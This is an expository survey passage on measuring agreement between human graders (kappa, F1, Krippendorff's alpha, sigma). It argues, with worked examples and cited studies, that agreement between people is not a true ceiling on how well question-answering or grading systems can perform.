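|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% |
| F1 for the grade "correct" | 0.94 |
| F1 for the grade "incorrect" | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the grades | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 |
| Scott's pi | 0.44 |

F1 here counts whole answers, not words. An automatic grader with an F1 of 0.94 has not necessarily done better than two people with a kappa of 0.46, because both numbers could describe the same grades. Kappa and correlation are not interchangeable either. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* proves that when graders disagree in only one direction, as they do here, kappa is always lower than the correlation, by up to about 0.13.

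There is one case in which kappa and F1 nearly coincide. Let *x* be the number of items that both people mark, *y* and *z* the numbers that only one of them marks, and *w* the number that neither marks. Then:

F1 = 2x / (2x + y + z)

kappa = 2(xw − yz) / [(x + y)(y + w) + (x + z)(z + w)]

F1 does not depend on *w*, the number of items that neither person marked. As *w* grows very large, the terms without *w* in the formula for kappa stop mattering, *w* cancels out, and kappa approaches F1. Evans (2025) demonstrates this in *F-measure* with *x* = 227, *y* = 31 and *z* = 50. F1 is 0.849, while kappa is 0.675 when *w* is 192. When *w* is 10,000, the formula gives a kappa of 0.845.

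This case arises when people mark stretches of text, such as the answer to a question on a Wikipedia page. Nobody knows exactly how many stretches they could have marked but didn't, but the number is enormous. Boguslav and Cohen therefore describe chance agreement in such tasks as effectively zero, and use this to justify comparing human agreement with a system's F1. More precisely, the chance that two people will mark the same stretch by accident is close to zero.

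The argument does not apply to grading, where *w*, the number of answers that both graders reject, is known and often small. In the example it was five.

### Verbal labels for kappa

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words, and the best-known labels are the ones Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* lists them as slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. But *Mapping the nomenclature, methodology, and reporting of studies that review methods* uses a scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate. The agreement between the graders with a kappa of 0.44 would be moderate on the first scale and weak on the second.

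Krippendorff's scale is stricter. In 1980 he suggested discounting results below 0.67, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and drawing definite ones at 0.8 or above. In an example from Di Eugenio and Glass, two people labelled 150 uses of "okay" in dialogue and agreed on 125. Kappa was 0.672 and pi was 0.663, so the choice of coefficient determined whether the labels were good enough for tentative conclusions.

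Krippendorff offered his scale only as a plausible standard, and he later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Amidei and colleagues call such cut-offs arbitrary. The cut-offs are conventions for describing a result and can't show whether grades are reliable enough for a particular use, which depends on how large a difference between systems the grades have to detect.

### Agreement between free texts

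Alpha can also measure agreement between people's written answers, rather than between graders, if researchers choose a way to calculate the distance between two texts. The formula is the same. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) defines Dₒ as the average distance between texts that different people wrote for the same item, and Dₑ as the average distance between texts written for different items, as a stand-in for random writing.

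A small example shows how much the agreement score depends on the choice of distance. Suppose three people answer the Napoleon question with "1804", "mai 1804" and "en mai 1804", and all three answer "Agra" when asked where the Taj Mahal is. Each question has three pairs of answers. Answers to different questions share no words, so Dₑ is 1 whether the distance is based on exact match or token F1.

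- **Exact match:** The three Napoleon pairs each have a distance of 1 and the three Agra pairs a distance of 0. Dₒ is 0.5, so alpha is 0.50.
- **One minus token F1:** The Napoleon distances are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.2. Dₒ is 0.17, so alpha is 0.83.
- **A judgment of meaning:** If the distance is 0 whenever two answers mean the same thing and 1 otherwise, and "1804" counts as equivalent to "mai 1804", alpha is 1.

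Even for the same annotators and answers, measured agreement depends on the distance used to compare the answers, because it determines which differences count as disagreement. A poor distance can make good annotators look unreliable or miss real errors. Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so "1804" is closer to the wrong answer "1805" than to "mai 1804".

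Braylan and colleagues found similar effects in real data. They applied four distances to the same crowdsourced translations from Japanese into English:

| Distance | Alpha | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU (a variant of BLEU for single sentences) | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore (similarity according to a language model) | 0.45 | 0.90 |

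All four values of alpha fall far below Krippendorff's cut-offs, although the researchers considered the translations acceptable overall. Alpha is also higher for Levenshtein distance than for BLEU or GLEU, even though earlier research suggests that BLEU and GLEU measure translation better. The problem is that alpha compares only two averages. Good translations of the same sentence can differ greatly yet still be much more alike than translations of different sentences.

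The researchers therefore propose another measure, sigma, which is the share of same-item distances for which fewer than 5% of different-item distances are smaller. For two made-up datasets with the same averages but different spreads, alpha was 0.33 for both, while sigma was 0.26 for one and 0.98 for the other.

Sigma is easier to interpret, but it is a weak test of agreement for question answering. It measures how often two people's answers to the same question are more alike than answers to unrelated questions, and even a right and a wrong answer might pass that test. Braylan and colleagues caution that agreement is not correctness and that a high sigma does not guarantee useful annotations.

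### Disagreement about factual answers

Some of the earliest evidence on how people grade free-text answers comes from TREC. Voorhees and Tice found that assessors at the first question-answering evaluation disagreed about correctness, but that their disagreements hardly changed the ranking of the systems. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) repeated the test after TREC began to require exact answers in 2002. Three assessors independently judged every response to 500 questions, using TREC's four labels: right, inexact, unsupported or wrong.

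The assessors disagreed on 1,886 of the 15,948 responses, or 11.8%. Overall agreement was high mainly because most responses were obviously wrong and easy to reject. At least one assessor chose a label other than "wrong" for 3,725 responses, and the assessors disagreed on about half of these. Unequal label rates like these also cause percent agreement and kappa to differ.

A third of the disagreements were only about whether a response was right or inexact. When the question was who Tom Cruise was married to, assessors disagreed about whether "Kidman" was enough without "Nicole" and whether "actress Nicole Kidman" said too much. They also disagreed about whether a date that was one day off was wrong or inexact, but this did not affect the scores, because only right answers earned credit. According to Voorhees's counts, 1,349 responses, or 8.5% of the total, had at least one vote for "right"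 and at least one for another label, so the assessors disagreed about whether to give them credit.

To see how much this mattered, Voorhees ranked the systems separately by each assessor's judgments and by the official ones, which combined all three. She compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.945 for rankings by number of right answers, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed order. It averaged 0.930 for the main TREC score, which also depended on how well systems' confidence matched the correctness of their answers. At the first evaluation, when systems could give five responses to each question, the average was 0.956.

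On the main score, 177 pairs of systems switched order across the three comparisons with the official ranking. Only four of these pairs had scores at least 0.05 apart, and none were 0.07 or more apart. Assessors could therefore disagree about many individual answers without changing which of two systems with clearly different scores ranked higher.

Stable rankings don't make the scores exact, because a stricter assessor may lower every system's score without changing the order. This is harmless when researchers only compare systems with each other, but it matters when they compare a system's score with a fixed human ceiling.

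### Grading whether two answers are equivalent

Graders agreed more closely in a later study that asked narrower questions. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected 23,260 ratings of answers that programs had given to SQuAD questions. They left out answers that exactly matched a reference. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, a reference answer and the program's answer, and worked through up to four yes-or-no questions:

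1. Is the program's answer completely different from the reference?
2. Would it convey at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

An answer counted as equivalent if the rater answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The test is deliberately one-sided because an answer can improve on the reference. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted a longer answer that also mentioned immunosuppressive medication. If the longer answer had been the reference, raters might have rejected "HIV/AIDS" alone for omitting the medication.

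About 2,500 of the examples had more than one rating. Two randomly chosen raters agreed 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.84. Raters judged 55% of all the answer pairs equivalent, so neither grade was rare and chance agreement was only about 50%, which is why alpha is close to what 92% agreement would suggest.

The choice of answers affected these numbers too. Suppose nine-tenths of the answers had been exact matches and every rater had accepted them. Percent agreement would have risen to about 99% and alpha to about 0.91, but the raters would have been no better at judging difficult answers.

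Bulian and colleagues first asked raters simply whether the second answer could replace the first, but raters were often confused about the details. Putting the exact criteria into the question worked better. Clearer criteria may be one reason these raters agreed more than the TREC assessors, who also had to decide whether a document supported the answer. The two studies differ in too many other ways to separate the causes.

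### When higher agreement is not an improvement

Amidei and colleagues warn that strict instructions can change what graders are measuring, even though clear ones can remove confusion. Their graders rated questions about a passage, some written by people and some by a program. After several revisions to the criteria, agreement among the seven graders in the final round was still below 0.67 on all four criteria, with a low of 0.11.

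The researchers discussed each disagreement with the graders and found five main causes:

- **Taste:** Some British graders disliked "in what city" and preferred "in which city".
- **Background knowledge:** People who knew the television series *Doctor Who* understood a garbled question about Time Lords, while others did not.
- **Assumptions:** One grader would not assume that "the Panthers" in a passage were the Carolina Panthers.
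- **Inferences:** One grader objected that a passage said where a book was printed, not where it was published.
- **Attention to detail:** Some graders missed that a question said "Palace of Four Windows" instead of "Four Winds".

Amidei and colleagues argue that if researchers kept writing a rule for each case, grading would eventually reward artificial language and penalise the variety of normal human writing. They suggest setting an upper as well as a lower limit on acceptable agreement, because unusually high agreement may mean the task has become too narrow to be interesting.

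Their argument is stronger for differences in taste than for lapses in attention to detail. A grader who overlooks "Windows" has made a mistake, and asking graders to check names carefully would not restrict anyone's language. Factual answers also leave less room for taste than the style of a question does. But the danger remains, because if TREC had raised agreement by ruling that a surname alone is never exact, systems would have lost credit for "Kidman", which some assessors considered a perfectly good answer.

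### Whether graders agree with themselves

Amidei and colleagues also recommend checking whether each grader gives an answer the same grade when they see it again. If graders don't, some of the disagreement between them comes from their own inconsistency rather than from differences of opinion.

Researchers rarely check how well annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label the same items again two weeks later. The tasks were to identify offensive language, judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and decide whether a word refers to something.

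On average, the workers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. Asking the same person twice therefore produced more than three-quarters as much disagreement (25.8%) as asking someone else (33.3%). Self-agreement was highest for the task about what words refer to, at 80.5%, and lowest for sentiment, at 69.2%.

These rates are probably worse than those for grading ordinary factual answers. The researchers deliberately chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, the sample was small, and some workers may not have been paying attention. None of the tasks involved grading answers to questions.

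Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would help explain why people disagree. Disagreement may reflect a difference of opinion if an annotator keeps giving the same label, or an ambiguous item if the annotator's label keeps changing. But the two experts who classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward often disagreed with each other, and their final classifications did not explain the agreement rates.

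Having the same graders repeat some of their grading can show how much of the disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. The gap between the two rounds needs to be long enough for graders to forget their first grades. Two earlier studies that varied the gap found that people became less consistent as it grew, but more than a quarter of the 56 papers did not give enough information to work out how long the gap was.

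## Why agreement between two people is not a mathematical upper limit

The idea of a human ceiling rests on a precise claim: a system cannot agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, write it as an inequality. If *f* is a measure of agreement, A₁ and A₂ are two people's labels for the same items, and M is the system's labels, the claim is:

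f(A₁, A₂) ≥ average of f(M, A₁) and f(M, A₂)

The claim is false, and a small example is enough to disprove it.

### Two fallible graders and a perfect system

Suppose two people grade a set of answers as correct or incorrect. Each grader is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because there are only two possible grades, two wrong grades always match, so the graders agree on 68% of the answers.

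A system that always gives the right grade agrees with either person whenever that person is right, which is 80% of the time. This is 12 points higher than the two people's agreement with each other, because both of them make mistakes and the system makes none.

An imperfect system can also agree with each grader more often than the graders agree with each other. If it is right with probability *s* and its mistakes are also independent, it agrees with each grader 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) of the time. This is more than the graders' 68% agreement when *s* is more than 0.8. For example, a system that is right 85% of the time would agree with each grader 71% of the time.

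Correcting for chance makes the gap look larger. Expected chance agreement is 50% in both comparisons, so kappa is 0.36 between the two people and 0.60 between the perfect system and either person. If each grader is right with probability *a*, kappa is (2a − 1)² for two graders and 2a − 1 for a grader and a perfect system. The limit in this example is therefore the square root of the kappa between the two people, and a system could exceed it only by predicting the graders' random mistakes.

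The square-root relation for kappa depends on the answers being evenly split between correct and incorrect. If 90% of the answers were correct, raw agreement would still be 68% and 80%, but the kappas would be 0.17 and 0.35, and the square root of 0.17 is 0.41 rather than 0.35.

Benchmarks often combine several people's labels, which widens the gap. The majority of three such graders is right 89.6% of the time: all three are right on 51.2% of the answers and exactly two on another 38.4%. A perfect system therefore matches the majority 89.6% of the time. A fourth person matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

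0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 73.8%

The perfect system's lead over a person has grown from 12 points to almost 16. The gap between its 89.6% agreement with the majority and the 68% agreement between two individuals is more than 21 points, partly because the majority is a more reliable reference than one person.

The claim also fails for questions with no single right answer. Suppose a share p₁ of people give one answer, p₂ give another, and so on. Two people picked at random match with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, while a system that always gives the most popular answer matches a random person with probability equal to the largest share. The sum of squares is an average of the shares, each weighted by its own size, so it cannot exceed the largest share. Human agreement is therefore a lower limit on what the best possible system could achieve. The two are equal only when every answer given is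 equally popular, which includes the case where everyone gives the same answer.

A system can match people's answers more often than they match each other's. On the blood question from Natural Questions, fourteen people meant the lungs, and 47% of pairs among them matched exactly after text clean-up. A system that answered "lungs" would have matched eight of the fourteen, or 57%. This is partly why the super-annotator outscored individual annotators.

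Any particular set of grades does have a true upper limit. If two graders agree on 68% of the answers, a system can match both of them on those answers but must contradict at least one of them on each of the rest. Its average agreement with the two therefore cannot exceed 68% + 16% = 84%. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* computes a similar bound for models of brain activity by finding the best possible predictions for data that researchers have already collected. No model can exceed such a bound, but the bound is too high because those predictions also fit the noise in the data.

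### Reliability and the noise ceiling

The square-root relation comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who showed in 1904 how unreliable measurements weaken correlations. In the theory that grew out of this work, each rating X is the sum of a true score T and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

The theory assumes that errors average zero, are unrelated to the true scores, and are unrelated from one rater to another. If the raters are also equally noisy, the correlation between two of them equals the reliability of one. Spearman's correction for attenuation then estimates how strongly two things would correlate without measurement error:

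corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. A perfect system has no random error, so its reliability is 1. Its corrected correlation with people's true scores is also 1, so its observed correlation with a person is √r_xx. If two raters correlate at 0.36, a perfect system correlates with each of them at 0.60.

The correction can be unstable when researchers estimate the reliabilities from small or noisy samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

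Averaging several people's ratings raises reliability. If one rater has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *n* raters:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.36 and three raters, this is 0.63, and its square root is 0.79. The perfect system's kappa with the majority of three graders in the earlier example is also 0.79.

Researchers who model brain activity call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, define it as the expected performance of the true model when the test data are noisy and the training data are unlimited. They note that this is one of many possible definitions, and that a more realistic one would account for limited training data.

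Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, adapted the idea to human ratings when some items have more ratings, or provoke more disagreement, than others. The ceiling is the correlation between the average ratings people gave and each item's expected average. If the theory is right, squaring the ceiling should give the correlation between two independent panels of raters. Cumlin checked this by splitting the eight ratings of each of 4,974 speech clips into two groups of four. The groups correlated at 0.80, and the squared ceiling estimated from only one group was also 0.80, so a perfect predictor would have correlated with either group at about 0.89. The estimate was less accurate for a speech dataset with much noisier ratings, where the squared ceiling was 0.26 and the groups correlated at 0.30.

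Some recent papers set the ceiling without taking the square root of the reliability. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) treats the correlation between two panels as the highest that a noiseless model could expect to reach, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability of the average rating as an upper bound. Under the usual assumptions, both ceilings are too low. If two panels correlate at 0.81, for example, a perfect model could reach 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026) takes the square root, which turns its reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84 into ceilings of about 0.85 to 0.92.

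Another common figure is the correlation between one person and the average of many. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses it as an upper bound for language-model graders, but warns that models may exceed it because it is only an estimate. Even if the estimate were exact, a model could exceed it if its scores were less noisy than one person's.

A single rater's agreement with a consensus can be far below the highest agreement a model could reach. In a test of spoken English as a second language, reported in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single trained rater's fluency scores correlated at 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, while the theoretical maximum for a perfect model was 0.99.

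*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* gives formulas for both figures. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρ is the reliability of the average score, a perfect system's ceiling is √ρ, and the score of a system as noisy as one person is √(ρ₁ρ). The paper applies them to two collections of student essays, each graded by two people. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements as more serious than small ones:

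| Quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over essay questions or traits | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people compared with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| A system as noisy as one person | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| A perfect system | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| A standard system using the language model BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| A stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The results for the stronger systems come from slightly different experiments, so they are not strictly comparable. But a perfect system could reach about 0.82 on ELLIPSE, and anyone who took human agreement as the limit would wrongly conclude that the standard system, at 0.538, had no room to improve. The gap between human agreement and the true ceiling is largest when raters are noisy, which is also when researchers are most likely to blame the data for a system's poor score.

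### When people make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that people's errors are independent. But two graders may share a false belief, misread the same ambiguous instruction or trust the same faulty reference answer. Suppose both believe that Napoleon's coronation was in May 1804, when he became emperor, and mark the correct answer, "December 1804", wrong. They agree completely, but a scoring system that accepts the answer is counted as making an error.

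The effect is easy to calculate when there are only two grades. If each grader is right with probability *a*, and both are wrong on a share *w* of the answers, they agree 2a − 1 + 2w of the time. A perfect system still agrees with each of them with probability *a*. For graders who are right 80% of the time:

| Share of answers both graders get wrong | The graders agree with each other | A perfect system agrees with each grader |
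|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 80% |

Two graders agree with each other more often than a perfect system agrees with either of them if they share more than half of their mistakes. Their agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they do. Two people who agree 90% of the time could each be right 94.7% of the time and make independent mistakes, in which case a perfect system would score 94.7% against either of them. They could also each be right only 80% of the time and share most of their mistakes, in which case a perfect system would score 80%.

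High agreement therefore does not prove that the ratings are correct. Averaging more ratings does not solve this problem, because it removes only the errors that differ between people. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* acknowledges that its ceilings may be too high if raters are biased in the same direction.

Shared mistakes don't make agreement between two people an upper limit. The system that best predicts people's grades can still agree with them at least as often as they agree with each other, but it is no longer the most accurate grader, because it has to reproduce their shared mistakes. It might learn to do this from training on the same people's labels. If graders make identical mistakes on 20% of answers, a system that imitates them perfectly would score 100% against their grades, while a system that grades every answer correctly would score 80%.

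Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what human errors do to a question-answering system's measured accuracy. If θ is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and people accept a share *s* of correct answers and a share *α* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose human graders accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly will then appear to be 74% accurate. If researchers know both acceptance rates, they can recover the true accuracy as (r − α) / (s − α), where r is the measured accuracy, s is the share of correct answers accepted, and α is the share of wrong answers accepted. In this example, that gives (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90.

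Graders' error rates are hard to estimate without answers already known to be correct or incorrect. If each answer has one human grade and nobody knows how reliable the graders are, the system's true accuracy generally can't be determined without further assumptions. Choi and colleagues point out that a language-model grader calibrated on imperfect human grades has been tested for agreement with the human graders, not for correctness. Correcting for the human errors requires the model's mistakes to be independent of the human graders' mistakes, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. This condition fails if the model and the humans tend to misgrade the same answers.

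### Agreement by luck

Two people can also agree because they happened to guess the same way. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how often this happens, using a model in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones.

Suppose two people label 1,000 items, agree on 900 and use each of two labels equally often, for a kappa of 0.8. If their disagreements come from random guessing, their guesses would also match half the time, so 100 disagreements suggest about 100 agreements by chance. About 11% of the agreed labels would then be noise, and at 95% confidence the figure could be as high as 13.8%. To be confident that no more than 5% of the agreed labels were noise, researchers could tolerate only 33 disagreements, a kappa of 0.93.

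Adding annotators can make the labels they agree on much less noisy, even if kappa is lower. If five people labelled the same 1,000 items and were unanimous on 660, kappa would probably be about 0.64, which is below the common cut-off of 0.67. But five people guessing between two labels would all agree only one time in sixteen, so at most 5% of the unanimous labels would be noise, at 95% confidence. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman conclude that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding a reliable subset of the data.

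Their model is also a special case in which human agreement is the limit. With a kappa of 0.8, about 800 of the 1,000 items are easy and 200 are hard. The best system can match either person on all the easy items and, on average, half of the hard ones. That makes 900, the same number on which the two people match each other. The system can't do better because opinion on each hard item is evenly split, which leaves no more popular answer to choose.

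Real disagreements are rarely split so evenly. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call their model a simplification and suggest adding degrees of difficulty and allowing for mistakes on easy items. Because the model leaves out shared mistakes on easy items, the 11% includes only agreement by chance.

### Estimating accuracy when the truth is unknown

Agreement can still put limits on accuracy if researchers make assumptions about people's errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to test whether a system is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody has the true labels.

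They first find an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. Suppose each annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right as they are in general. Two annotators with accuracy *a* are then both right at least a² of the time, so they must agree at least that often. It follows that:

a ≤ √(agreement)

For the two graders who agree 68% of the time, the limit is 82.5%, a little above their actual accuracy of 80%. The strict version of the theorem also includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit when there are few annotators, to 91.7% for these two graders.

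The system's agreement with the combined human labels is a lower limit on its accuracy if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to choose the right label as any particular wrong one. If this lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test in which systems decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of its 10,000 test items. The limit on the annotators' average accuracy was 87.9%, or 90.4% in the strict version, and a model called SemBERT matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. The researchers were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. On a test with five grades of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1%, below the annotators' limit of 66.0%,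 so the method could not show that the model was better.

The 99.9% covers only the chance that an unusual sample of items produced the result, not the chance that the assumptions are wrong. They could be wrong because a model trained on human labels might well repeat the annotators' mistakes. If annotators were right 80% of the time and all made identical mistakes, a model that copied them perfectly would have a calculated lower limit on its accuracy of 100%, although its real accuracy would be 80%.

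Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people judged the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. The assumptions held, but the models were trained on computer-generated images, so they probably had little chance to pick up people's mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions on each new task.

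### Systems that have exceeded human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen found no source for the supposed limit and also looked for counterexamples. A professional search service used Google Scholar to find about 100 papers that mentioned both human agreement and F-measure. Boguslav and Cohen then excluded papers in which human agreement was higher than the system's score, or which did not explicitly discuss the relationship between the two. The six remaining papers covered 20 systems that had scored above human agreement.

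This selection is reasonable for disproving a universal claim, since one valid counterexample is enough. But it doesn't show how often systems exceed human agreement, because the search excluded systems that fell short. None of the six papers was about question answering. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in trial testimony and spotting German words that learners had stressed wrongly.

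The comparisons also mix different measures. System performance was usually measured by F1, but one paper used precision, and some agreement figures were kappas. In the lie-detection study, human kappa was only 0.01 to 0.20, so a system could have a much higher F1 without agreeing with people any better than they agreed with each other. The justification given for comparing kappa with F1 applies when annotators mark stretches of text, but several of the tasks were ordinary classification.

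Clinical TempEval, a competition to find events and times in medical records, is a more convincing example. Many systems matched or beat the agreement between annotators, and a few also beat the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels. The second comparison is closer because it measures people and systems against the same final labels.

Among the 20 systems, the median score was 0.836 and the median human agreement was 0.75. The two had a correlation of 0.81, which Boguslav and Cohen take as evidence that the results were not just noise. However, selecting only systems that scored above human agreement would produce some correlation by itself. If one draws pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps only those in which the second is larger, the remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation of 0.51 across all the systems they examined, including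 those below human agreement, is better evidence of a real relationship.

*Learn2Agree* (2021) compares people and models on the same measure. Its model agreed with annotators about the protective movements of people with chronic pain slightly more than the best annotator did (an agreement ratio of 1.055 compared with 1.045), but the same method did worse than the best annotator on a set of X-ray images. Xu and colleagues cite a similar result from Goldberg in 1970, in which a model trained to imitate experts' predictions predicted better than the experts did.

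### Simulating annotators and a model

Richie and colleagues used simulations to find out when a model can exceed human agreement. Each item was a single number, *x*, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators labelled it positive with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Items with a high value of *x* were usually positive, those with a low value were usually negative, and those near zero were almost equally likely to be either. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) on the combined training labels, compared it with each annotator on the test items, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

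| | Two annotators | Model and annotator |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The model did better because it gave every item its more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. Its kappa is fairly close to 0.40, the square root of the annotators' kappa.

The researchers then made the simulation more realistic in four ways. They let one annotator be more willing than the other to label items positive, made the annotators more consistent, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and made the model choose labels partly at random. They ran 400 simulations for each of the 54 combinations of settings.

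On average, the model scored below human agreement in eight of the 54 cases. In all eight, it lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven it also chose partly at random. In the eighth, the two annotators had identical standards and were very consistent, and the hidden information mattered a great deal. Hidden information has much the same effect as shared mistakes, because it makes people agree for reasons that aren't available to the model.

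Differences between the annotators helped the model. If one was too strict and the other too lenient, the model learned a standard in between and ended up closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model's agreement with the annotators also exceeded their agreement with each other under conditions that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a human kappa of 0.61, slightly different annotators and a little missing information.

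The 46 wins shouldn't be read as a success rate, because the researchers chose how much information to hide so that the model would win in some conditions and lose in others. The model also trained on the same two annotators it was tested against, so it could learn a standard between theirs. A language model that grades answers without such training has no comparable opportunity.

Mistaking human agreement for an upper limit can lead researchers to collect new data unnecessarily. Richie and colleagues write that SimLex-999, a dataset of word-similarity ratings, was created partly because programs had already reached human agreement on older datasets. If human agreement was not the limit, those datasets could still have measured progress.

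### What human agreement does predict

Human agreement helps predict how well a system will do, even though it is not an upper limit. Across the first set of simulations, agreement between annotators correlated with the model's performance at 0.48. Richie and colleagues suggest that this relationship, together with years of models falling short of human agreement, made the idea of a ceiling seem natural.

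Studies of language tasks have found the same pattern. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), models trained to predict individual annotators' labels did better on annotators who agreed more with others, while the number of labels an annotator had supplied made no clear difference. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response in a set of conversations, and a language-model grader matched the most common rating more often when more of the five had chosen it.

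The true ceiling is higher than the agreement itself, but low agreement still lowers it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language-model graders with workers. Its human ratings, averaged by occupation, had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. The ceiling is the square root of that, 0.30, so even a perfect grader would have correlated only weakly with the ratings. The paper warns that this figure depends on its assumptions and is not a universal ceiling. The reported uncertainty in the underlying correlation would also put the ceiling between about 0.14 and 0.40.

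Researchers can raise this kind of ceiling by collecting more ratings per item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that the highest attainable correlation with people's ratings of how safe a place looks would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Noisy labels also make systems harder to tell apart. If two question-answering systems are right 90% and 80% of the time, and the graders are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the systems will appear to be 74% and 68% accurate. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, and detecting it would take at least roughly three times as many questions. If the graders were right only 60% of the time, the gap would be two points and detecting it would take at least 25 times as many questions. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two equally good systems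 could differ by up to 3.9 percentage points by chance on their 900 agreed labels.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, used this argument to judge whether a dataset of 343 web pages could still measure progress in detecting controversial topics. Foley simulated a person's performance by drawing one annotator's label for each page and scoring it against either another annotator's label or the average. Scores were in AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above a non-controversial one. The median simulated score was 0.852 against another label and 0.890 against the average. The best published system had reached 0.856, and Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels, because a system that beat the simulated people might only have learned noise.

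This version of the human ceiling is about measurement, and it is much easier to defend than the claim about systems. But the simulated scores represent a single person's performance, not a perfect system's, so a better system could score higher. The 0.856 was also slightly below the range of 0.862 to 0.917 that Foley's most favourable simulation usually produced. The dataset may have been too small and noisy to confirm further progress, but the simulation doesn't show that progress was impossible.

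## What it shows when a system scores above the human figure

According to the AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, the best F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.8% in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.2% in September 2018, a little over two years after the benchmark appeared. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, the best score rose from 66.3% in May 2018 to above the human score of 89.5% by March 2019. In 2020 the best systems reached 95.4% on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.0% on SQuAD 2.0.

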